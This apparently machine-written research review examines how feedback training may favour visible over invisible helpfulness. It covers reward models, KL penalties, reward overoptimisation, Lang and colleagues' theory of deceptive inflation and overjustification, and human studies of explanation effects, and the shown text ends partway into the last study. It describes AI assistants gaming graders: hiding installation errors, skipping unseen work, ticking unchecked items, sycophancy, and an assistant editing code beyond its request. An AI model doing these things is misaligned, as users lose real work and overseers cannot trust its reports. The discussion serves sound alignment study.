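# Preference for visible over invisible helpfulness in feedback-trained models

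## Visible and invisible help, and how models learn from feedback

Companies train large language models partly on feedback. People, or programs that stand in for them, score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Graders cannot reward a benefit they do not notice, so there is reason to suspect that feedback training favours visible help, such as a long explanation or an announced repair, over invisible help, such as preventing a fault. This is hard to test because researchers' measurements also tend to miss the help that graders overlook.

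### One bug, two fixes

A small company's software reads the delivery date 03/11/2026 as 11 March when the customer meant 3 November. An employee asks two AI assistants to fix the bug. Each corrects the faulty line, and the company's tests pass both times.

While fixing the date bug, the quiet assistant finds another fault in the same file. The code converts every timestamp with a fixed one-hour offset. This works in winter, but once the clocks go forward in March, orders placed just after midnight will be filed under the previous day. The quiet assistant corrects this too, but its one-line reply mentions only the date bug. The explaining assistant doesn't change the time-zone code. Its reply has four paragraphs on date formats and ends with a list of ticked items: found the cause, corrected the parser, ran the tests, considered edge cases.

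Side by side, the explaining assistant's reply looks more careful. Only someone who reads the changed code closely, and knows that a fixed time-zone offset gives the wrong time during daylight saving time, would choose the other reply.

Visible help is a benefit, or a sign of one, that the person or system grading a response can notice while grading it. Invisible help is a real benefit that the grader does not notice at that time. The definitions are deliberately asymmetric, so a ticked item counts as visible help even if it reflects no real benefit. Whether help is visible depends on the grader. An engineer who happened to try a July timestamp would notice the time-zone repair immediately.

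A benefit can be invisible to raters in three ways, all of which apply to the time-zone repair. The response may not show it, as when an assistant checks forty figures against their source without saying so. The benefit may also come after the rating. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe a similar problem with harm. They asked raters to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. Or the benefit may be that the assistant avoided a mistake, such as including a false citation or changing a function that already worked.

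Silence is not a virtue in itself, though. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing the requested one, but not necessarily to fix them. By that standard, the quiet assistant overstepped. One sentence about March would have served the company better and made the help visible with little extra effort. Restraint is harder to make visible, because listing the mistakes a reply avoided would not be useful.

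### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and Ouyang and colleagues extended it to a wide range of instructions. Current pipelines are more complex but use the same core method.

Training starts from a model that has already learned to predict text and then to imitate answers that people wrote. Developers sample several answers to each prompt, and a rater (a person who scores or compares outputs) says which is better. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Many prompts came from customers, so the raters had to infer what a stranger had wanted. They agreed with one another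 about 73% of the time. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an RLHF textbook, that the winning answer may not be good, because it only has to be better than the alternatives shown. If none of the sampled answers repairs the time-zone code, raters cannot choose one that does.

These comparisons train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The link between comparisons and numbers is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of an accompanying course, derives it as follows. Give each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$, and let the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ be

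$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ allows the score $r_i$ to be any real number. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, it minimises $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$.

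The formula uses only the difference between two replies' scores. If 73% of raters pick the explaining assistant's reply, it scores about one point higher, and if 88% pick it, about two points higher. If two replies have identical wording but only one contains the time-zone repair, raters who cannot see the repair will split evenly, and the best-fitting gap is zero, however much the repair is worth to the company.

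The single number also combines qualities that a developer might want to separate. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among them. In its sample comparison, the answer "Paris." loses to one that adds how long the city has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower. The label shows that the rater preferred the fuller answer, but not whether they valued the extra facts or merely the look of a fuller answer.

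### Optimising against the score

The model in training, which the field calls the policy, now writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon and colleagues give the full reward as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The first term is the reward model's score. The second subtracts a penalty when the policy $\pi$ makes an answer much more probable than the starting model did, with $\beta$ setting the penalty's strength. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Stiennon and colleagues include the penalty to keep the policy from producing only one kind of answer, and to keep its answers similar to the text used to train the reward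 model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly explains that a policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

This objective has an exact solution: each answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The odds of the explaining reply over the quiet one therefore grow by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap in score. With a gap of one and $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is about seven. The penalty limits the drift whether or not the drift helps anyone.

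When two replies differ only in the hidden repair, the reward gap is zero, so the exact solution leaves their relative odds unchanged. Real training only approximates that solution, but rewarding visible help should still reduce invisible help only if the two compete, for example for effort or for space in the answer, or if training erodes invisible help by accident.

Some developers skip the reward model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes one way to do this, direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. The raters' choices still determine what counts as better, so the question of whether training favours visible help remains.

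Whatever the method, the score is a proxy reward that stands in for the benefit developers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy while the intended benefit stays flat or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how the two diverge. Because querying people throughout training costs too much, the study used a large "gold" reward model to represent true preferences and to label the data for smaller proxy models. According to Lambert's summary in *Lecture 9*, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score peaked and then fell. In this setup, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although the result may depend on the settings.

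Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same pattern with human raters. Optimising lightly against the reward model improved the summaries, but with heavy optimisation the model's scores became anti-correlated with people's preferences. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that a developer who watches only the reward and the KL divergence gets no warning of this, because both can look healthy throughout.

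### Judges, rubrics and tests

A grader is whatever assigns the score in training. It can be a person, a reward model or an AI judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare answers. One widely used prompt, which Lambert reproduces, instructs the model to act as an impartial judge of two replies, explain its assessment and then name a winner or a tie. According to Lambert, AI judges tend to do worse than purpose-trained reward models on grading benchmarks, but they are cheap to set up and common in training pipelines.

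Judges often use a rubric, a weighted checklist usually written for one prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues pair each training conversation with criteria for what a response should do and which failures it should avoid. In one of their examples, a warehouse director wants brighter status lights on a fleet of 620 robots within fifty minutes, and brightness is part of the firmware. The rubric rewards choosing the lowest-risk workable path over a broad cosmetic rollout, providing concrete rollback controls, and stating the remaining risk plainly.

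So a rubric can make restraint visible to graders, provided that its writer thought of it. If the writer of a rubric for the date bug had never noticed the fixed offset, the rubric would have no line for the repair. Instructions can also favor visible help. Under the helpfulness criteria in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that handle images as well as text, highly structured, detailed responses should get relatively high scores, and brief ones cannot get high scores. A grader who follows these criteria will prefer the assistant that explains, regardless of personal taste.

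Automatic tests are the form of grading least affected by how helpful a response looks. A program can check a mathematical answer, or whether a reply follows an instruction to use only lower-case letters. In a test suite, the four paragraphs on date formats earn no credit, and neither does the time-zone repair unless somebody wrote a test with a summer timestamp. Much work has no adequate test. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt attributes much of current models' misbehaviour to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks.

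Developers combine several graders in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published rules and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model.

### Four links

The claim that feedback training leads models to replace invisible help with visible help consists of four linked claims, and evidence for one may not settle the next.

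1. **Raters favour visible help.** Offered two answers of equal real worth, people choose the one with more on display. Testing this takes experiments that vary the display and hold the worth fixed.

2. **Graders copy or enlarge that preference.** Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries, then compared the originals with the edited versions. Where the improvement also made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time and a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model only 62.6%. The reward model leaned further toward length than the people did.

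3. **Training shifts the policy toward visible help.** A biased grader need not produce a biased model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that some reward errors do no harm in training and some even help. A reward model's accuracy at ranking answers is often a poor guide to the quality of the policy, so an audit of the grader cannot replace a training run.

4. **Invisible help falls as a result.** The policy might learn to write four paragraphs and go on repairing time zones. Only a measurement of the hidden benefit itself, with and without the training, can settle that.

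One early result is evidence against a crude version of the fourth link. Ouyang and colleagues found that when answers were supposed to use only a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model they trained it from. Not making things up is a form of invisible help, and training on demonstrations and rankings increased it. But raters could check these answers against the supplied text, which they can't do in harder cases.

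### Sycophancy, deception and useful explanation

Lambert defines sycophancy as flattering users or over-agreeing with their stated beliefs, even at the expense of truth. It requires a user with a view or a feeling to cater to. The employee with the date bug has no opinion about time zones, and the explaining assistant's reply could be preferred even if it contained no agreement or praise.

The two biases can still have the same cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI thought that several changes, including a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025,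 a post on the company's community forum). Users click soon after they get an answer, but the consequences of bad advice may take months to appear, as they do with the time-zone fault.

Deception requires a false impression, and every sentence in the explaining assistant's reply may be true. The reply would be deceptive if the assistant ticked "considered edge cases" without having considered any. Theorists use a separate term, overjustification, for honest display whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

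Visible help is often worthwhile. Lambert compares models before and after preference training and finds that the trained models present the same facts in a more usable order, with the definition first and then headings and numbered lists. The four paragraphs on date formats might let the employee catch the next such bug without help. Stiennon and colleagues checked how much of their models' success came from length alone. Controlling for length reduced people's preference for the trained model's summaries over human-written ones by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the largest model's summaries about 65% of the time. Longer answers after training are therefore weak evidence of a fault. The term "length bias" applies only when the extra length adds no value and the grader still scores the answer higher for it.

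## Theory: what a rater who sees only part of the work teaches a model

An explanation serves partly to stop the rater from misjudging the work. How valuable that is depends on what raters assume about the things they cannot see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) builds a mathematical theory around those assumptions. Its motivating example is people who give a ChatGPT answer a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages that the model consulted. The theory keeps the standard account of RLHF except for the premise that raters see everything that matters.

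### Scoring what the rater believes

Take an assistant that installs software by typing commands on a user's computer. Everything that happens on the machine forms a sequence of states, $s$, and the sequence's true value to the user is its return, $G(s)$. The policy has access to the full states. The rater sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, which gives a probability to each sequence $s'$ that might lie behind the log. The rater then scores the log by its believed return, the average value of what might have happened:

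$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

The rater chooses between two logs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with believed returns as the scores, but the learning algorithm treats each choice as a judgement of the actual work. With unlimited comparisons, and if the states fully determine the logs, the algorithm recovers the believed return $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. Reinforcement learning then favours the policy $\pi$ with the highest average believed return, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, although the user wanted the one with the highest average true return, $J(\pi)$. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

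Invisible help can still earn credit in this theory, because a rater who trusts the assistant will assume that some unseen work took place. But an assistant that did nothing and left the same log would get the same credit.

### Two ways for ratings to go wrong

Lang and colleagues measure the rater's mistakes with two quantities. The overestimation error of a piece of work is the amount by which its believed return exceeds its true return, and the underestimation error is the shortfall in the other direction:

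$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)).$$

At most one of them is above zero for any given sequence. Averaging over everything a policy does gives $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$, and these account exactly for the gap between how good the policy looks and how good it is:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi).$$

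The theory defines two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, normally the one with the highest true return, and neither definition involves intent. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error and believed return are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its underestimation error and true return are both lower.

Overjustification is the less intuitive of the two, since it can leave the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues illustrate it with a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. The advisor would learn more about last week's work if the student spent the full hour on it, but they would have no time to plan.

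The main result, Theorem 4.5, concerns cases where training on ratings picks the wrong policy. If a policy gets the highest ratings but is not truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any truly best policy that is rated lower.

The proof compares the policy with the highest ratings to the truly best policy. The highest-rated policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so its gap $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. Since the gap equals $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$, its overestimation error must be higher or its underestimation error lower. The first case meets the definition of deceptive inflation because the believed return is also higher, and the second meets the definition of overjustification because the true return is also lower.

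The theorem does little more than sort failures into kinds. It gives no estimate of how often they happen, how much harm they do or which kind to expect. The kind to expect depends on what the rater believes, as a small example shows.

### Silent work, long logs and no work

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs Python and can then also install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The NumPy installer logs only errors by default, so a successful installation adds nothing to the log. The assistant can turn on detailed logging, which proves the installation happened but produces pages of output the user would rather not see.

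In a simplified version, the installation always works. A silent installation is worth 5 to the user, the same installation with long logs is worth 4, and skipping it is worth 0. A rater who sees an empty log believes with probability $p$ that the assistant did the work, so the rater gives the log a score of $5p$.

| What the assistant does | True worth | Score | Score if $p = 0.5$ | Score if $p = 0.9$ |
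|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs silently | 5 | $5p$ | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Installs with long logs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | $5p$ | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The rater prefers long logs when $5p < 4$, or $p < 0.8$. A rater who thinks there is a 50% chance that the work happened undervalues the silent installation by 2.5 points. Training on that rater's choices teaches the assistant to produce long logs, which give the user proof of the work but one point less value. This is overjustification, the theory's clearest case of visible help displacing invisible help.

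When $p$ is above 0.8, the empty log scores highest, but this does not favour quiet work over no work, because the rater cannot tell them apart. At $p = 0.9$, an assistant that installs NumPy silently and one that never installs it both score 4.5. With an exact tie, training does not change the assistant's starting habits, but even a small penalty for doing the work would lead the assistant to skip it.

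In the original example, attempting the installation has a downside of this kind, because it can fail and leave a visible error. Skipping the installation avoids that risk and produces the same empty log as success, so it earns higher ratings than a quiet attempt at every level of trust. No rater in this example teaches the assistant to work quietly and competently, because sceptical raters teach it to produce long logs and trusting raters teach it to skip the job.

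The possibility of failure also lowers the level of trust at which the lesson changes. If the installation succeeds with probability $c$ and long logs cost the user $r$, skipping overtakes long logs once the rater's trust exceeds

$$\frac{c(6 - r) - 1}{5}.$$

If the installation always succeeds and $r = 1$, the threshold is 0.8, as in the simplified version. If it succeeds only half the time, the threshold falls to 0.3.

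### Hidden errors and penalised restraint

In a companion example, the assistant installs drivers for a graphics card and then has to decide whether to try installing CUDA, the software that lets programs compute on the card. The drivers are worth 1, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The assistant can attempt the installation openly, attempt it with a command that discards any error messages, or stop after the drivers. If a failure is hidden, the user loses a further $r$.

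If the log shows only the drivers, the rater has to guess whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. The rater assigns probability $h$ to a hidden failure. Reporting a failure lowers the score by 5, while hiding it lowers the score by $h(5 + r)$. When an attempt is worthwhile, training favours hiding errors whenever $h < 5/(5+r)$. With $r = 1$, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure for training to favour reporting it.

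If CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of working, the model should stop after installing the drivers. But Lang and colleagues show that as long as CUDA has any chance of working, stopping is never the highest-scoring policy, however suspicious the rater is. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log. Trying to install CUDA and hiding any error produces the same log if the attempt fails and a visible success if it works, so this policy always scores higher than stopping.

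A very suspicious rater discourages the cover-up, but the assistant then learns to make the ill-advised attempt openly rather than hold back, because the rater prefers a visible failure to a log that might conceal one. In this example, then, some other option always scores higher than restraint, whatever the rater believes. This result depends on the assistant being able to hide failures. If it could not suppress errors, an empty log would prove that it had stopped.

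### The toy experiments

Lang and colleagues also ran these examples as small training experiments. They learned a reward for each state from 28 pairs of event sequences, using the choice probabilities of a synthetic rater, and then computed the best policy for that reward. They set $r$ to 1, and the losses below follow from the values in the two examples.

| Task and chance of success | What the rater believes about an ambiguous log | Truly best action | Learned action | Value lost |
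|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy, 0.5 | 0.1 that the installation happened | Install silently | Install with long logs | 0.5 |
| NumPy, 0.5 | 0.9 that the installation happened | Install silently | Skip | 2 |
| CUDA, 0.5 | 0.5 that it hides a failure | Install openly | Install and hide errors | 0.5 |
| CUDA, 0.1 | 0.9 that it hides a failure | Stop | Install openly | 3.5 |

The trusting NumPy rater causes a loss four times as large as the sceptical one. The sceptical rater's preference leads to long logs, which are a nuisance, but the user still gets a working library.

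Ten repetitions of each run gave identical policies. When the experimenters varied the NumPy rater's trust and the penalty for long logs, the learned behaviour changed about where the formula predicted, except in four cases where the policy kept long logs although the theory predicted skipping them. This agreement is more a check on the algebra than evidence about language models, because the synthetic rater was built to satisfy the theory's assumptions and the policy has only a handful of actions.

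The paper's results class the policy that skips NumPy as overjustification as well as deceptive inflation, which is odd because the policy displays nothing. The definition of overjustification requires only that a policy lower both the underestimation error and the true return. Skipping the installation lowers the true return, and it also removes the underestimation that sometimes occurs when a policy installs NumPy quietly. The formal term is therefore wider than "costly honest display", and anyone who applies it to a real model still has to look at what the model did.

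### Paying for part of a job

The raters in these examples give unseen work some credit by guessing. Economists had already studied a harsher arrangement, in which unmeasured work earns nothing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Teachers could also cheat. In 1989 a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a teacher who had given her geography students test answers to improve her own performance rating.

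In the formal version, a worker divides effort between a measured task, $t_1$, and an unmeasured one, $t_2$, at a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$. The employer receives a benefit $B(t_1, t_2)$, but sees only a noisy signal of $t_1$ and pays a wage that rises with the signal at rate $\alpha$. If the worker would put some effort into both tasks, the best rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\, C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + \rho\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

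The subscripts stand for derivatives, so $B_2$ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The denominator reflects the worker's dislike of risk, $\rho$, and the noise in the signal, $\sigma^2$. The argument depends mostly on the sign of $C_{12}$, which is positive if effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly. In that case the employer should weaken the reward for measured work, and sometimes make it negative. If $C_{12}$ is negative, each task makes the other easier, and the employer should reward measured work more strongly.

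Rewarding an AI assistant for explanations could plausibly reduce or increase the invisible help it gives. Writing four paragraphs on date formats might use up effort that could have gone into checking the rest of the file, which would reduce invisible help. Or explaining how the code handles dates might lead the assistant to the faulty time-zone offset, which would increase it. We cannot determine from the economics which case applies.

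Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result concerns a home-renovation contractor. The client can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Suppose the job is worthless without some effort on these unmeasured things, and the contractor can move effort freely between tasks. With any bonus for punctuality, the contractor puts all their effort into finishing on time, which makes the job worthless. A fixed wage with no bonus is better, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

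The proof also assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without an incentive and don't mind how they divide it. RLHF has no fixed wage, but a strong KL penalty is a rough counterpart because it limits how much the score can change the model, so the result depends more on how careful the starting model already was. The comparison is weaker elsewhere, since a worker shifts effort because effort is a burden, while a policy has no such burden unless its training or computing budget creates one.

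AI researchers have nevertheless used the comparison for years. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) likens a faulty reward to a contract that fails to cover every contingency, and argues that AI researchers, like people who draft contracts, should plan for the gaps instead of expecting to close them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also relates reward design to the economics of workers whose actions an employer cannot fully observe.

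### Scores that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, replace the worker with an optimiser whose objective includes no penalty for effort. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The designer writes a proxy that covers only some of these attributes. They all draw on limited resources, so past a certain point one can rise only if another falls.

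Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute could still fall, lowering it slightly would free resources for an attribute in the proxy and raise the proxy score, so that state would not be the optimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this might not be a bad outcome, since the gains could outweigh the losses. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the losses must outweigh the gains. Roughly, every large enough change to the world has to be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far. Under those conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's welfare below any chosen level. Diminishing returns are a typical cause, because each further gain in the proxy is worth less while the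 sacrifices it requires do more harm.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designer values four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Total value is their sum, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The best balance gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Optimising a proxy that covers only revenue and engagement would raise those two to about 7.1 each. If the other two fell only to zero, the total would be about 14. In the paper's simulation, total value rises at first, then levels off and declines, and the same happens with every other pair of attributes. Early improvement is therefore no evidence that the proxy is safe to optimise further.

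Several of these assumptions fit language models poorly. The proof assumes that the proxy always rises with more of what it measures, but a rater can tire of a long explanation. It also assumes that the optimiser pushes the proxy as far as it will go, which a KL penalty or early stopping prevents. The assumption of scarce resources matters most, because the proof depends on trading invisible help for visible help, and that trade is possible only where the two compete.

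The paper also offers two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes fixed while the proxy improves, which is difficult if nobody has listed them. The other is to revise the proxy at short intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees improvement up to a point, if the steps are small enough and the optimiser wastes nothing. But the person has to inspect the full state of the world at every revision, including the attributes outside the proxy, and a rater who cannot see the time-zone repair would not know to add it to the proxy.

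### Would a better rater solve the problem?

Lang and colleagues prove that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ if the rater knows exactly which policy produced the work and reasons perfectly about how that policy behaves. Such an ideal rater would give an empty log 5 points if the assistant always installs NumPy and 0 if it never does, because the rater would rely far more on its knowledge of the policy than on the log.

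The paper calls these conditions unrealistic, and a standard training pipeline makes them harder to meet. Raters compare outputs from one version of the policy, and a reward model trained on those comparisons then scores later versions. Suppose a rater's 90% trust in empty logs is correct at the time of the comparisons. If training then moves the assistant towards skipping the work, the reward model will keep giving empty logs 4.5 points until someone collects new comparisons.

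Improving how the rater scores the same observations would not be enough. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant can take three actions. The best action usually looks identical to a second, worse action, but occasionally produces the visibly different outcome of the third. If the rater scores the shared appearance higher than that outcome, the assistant learns the second action, which produces the higher-scoring appearance every time. If the rater scores it lower, the assistant learns the third action. No way of scoring appearances makes the assistant learn the best action, so the only solution is to change what the rater can see or knows about the policy.

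A rater's misleading impression does not prove that training selected a bad action. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the ratings favor the best available action even though the rater overestimates it, and others in which the ratings favor a poor action that the rater underestimates.

The theory also doesn't let the assistant tell the rater directly how the work went, which is central to the explaining assistant's reply. Observations in the theory depend on the state of the environment and not directly on the assistant's actions. Lang and colleagues mention that an assistant could make such reports, with the example of a system that manages someone's money and falsely reports that it is growing, but they set this possibility aside. A list of ticked items is this kind of report. It can be false, and it takes far less work to produce than the long logs in the NumPy example.

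### Extending the theory to real raters

Lang and colleagues assume a single rater with fixed values who averages over complete histories of what might have happened, though they acknowledge that people don't do this. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces the histories with features, such as whether a proof is correct or whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. The true return is the sum of the features that are present, each weighted by how much the rater values it. The believed return uses the same weights but sums the features the rater thinks are present.

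This change extends the theory to raters who see everything but still misjudge it. Someone might read every line of the date-bug fix and not realise that a fixed offset fails in summer. Lang and Forré give the example of a person who can see an entire attempted proof but lacks the skill to check it. Their work is purely theoretical, though they point to experiments in which trained models misled evaluators who had little time or expertise.

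*RLHS* (2025) argues that the problem comes from human uncertainty in general, whether about what people are looking at or about what will happen next. On this view, the problem also affects benefits that arrive later. An employee who can see the whole file in December but cannot foresee the errors in March is in much the same position as one who sees only a log.

Whether real raters judge through beliefs of this kind is an empirical question. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested a related question, whether raters' preferences depend on how capable they think the AI is. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who expects perfect driving should prefer the cliff road, but if the trained car drives imperfectly, that preference could send it over the edge.

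Dandekar and colleagues found that priming human participants with different beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences by a statistically significant amount. In separate simulations, raters who assumed a perfect agent often produced worse policies than raters with more accurate expectations. The NumPy example suggests that telling raters an assistant is reliable could change which kind of behaviour their feedback rewards, even if every log stayed the same. The researchers did not test that prediction, because they varied beliefs about what an agent could do, while the NumPy rater has to guess what the assistant has already done.

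## Experiments on people: explanations, length and displayed effort

A rater with an empty log has to guess what the assistant did, and the theory treats that guess as a free parameter. Experiments on people come close to measuring it. Researchers show different people the same answer with varying amounts of explanation, citation or visible effort, then record how much each person trusts or prefers it. Since the answer doesn't change, any increase in ratings is due to what was displayed with it.

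Some of that credit may be deserved, because an explanation can help a reader catch a mistake. The most useful experiments therefore also test whether people become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was correct. In the part of the study that varied length, 179 participants each judged 40 answers to exam or trivia questions. The model's answer to each question stayed the same while the text around it varied. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version had about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

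Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. The Bayes factor for long explanations over short ones was 25, which means the data were 25 times more probable if length affected confidence than if it did not. For short explanations over none, it exceeded 100. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence, so even a small effect can produce a large Bayes factor.

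The longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a participant rated a right answer higher than a wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare version, and the analysis moderately favoured no real difference. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so they contained useful information that the explanations did not convey.

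Brief statements of certainty did convey some of the model's internal confidence. The researchers reanalysed the responses, keeping only cases where the stated certainty ("I am not sure", "I am sure") matched that confidence. In those cases, participants distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better than people who had read the models' default explanations.

### Explanations of right and wrong answers

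To test whether an explanation helps at all, a study needs to include answers without one. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The accuracy figures below average the results for Theta's right and wrong answers.

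| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy | Rating of justification (1–7), right / wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 2.58 / 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 5.52 / 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 4.45 / 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 5.99 / 5.44 |

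Participants often agreed with wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided. Explanations made participants follow Theta more often, by 11 points when it was right and by almost 5 points when it was wrong. Explanations raised overall accuracy slightly, but sources alone raised it more.

Participants, however, rated an explanation without sources as a better justification for the answer than sources without an explanation, and they rated explanations of right and wrong answers almost identically. The size of the increase from 2.58 without an explanation to 5.52 with one means little, because an answer with no explanation is bound to score low for justification. But a developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward explanations over sources, although the sources left people better informed.

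Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Among correct answers without sources, 71.4% of participants wanted to ask one when Theta gave no explanation, compared with 28.2% when it did. The drop was similar when Theta was wrong.

Some explanations revealed the mistake. For example, Theta wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so the share is about half. Participants did better on wrong answers with contradictions like this one. An explanation can therefore help a careful rater if the error is visible in the text.

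### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The graduates could follow the problems but would struggle to solve them. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25.

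| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

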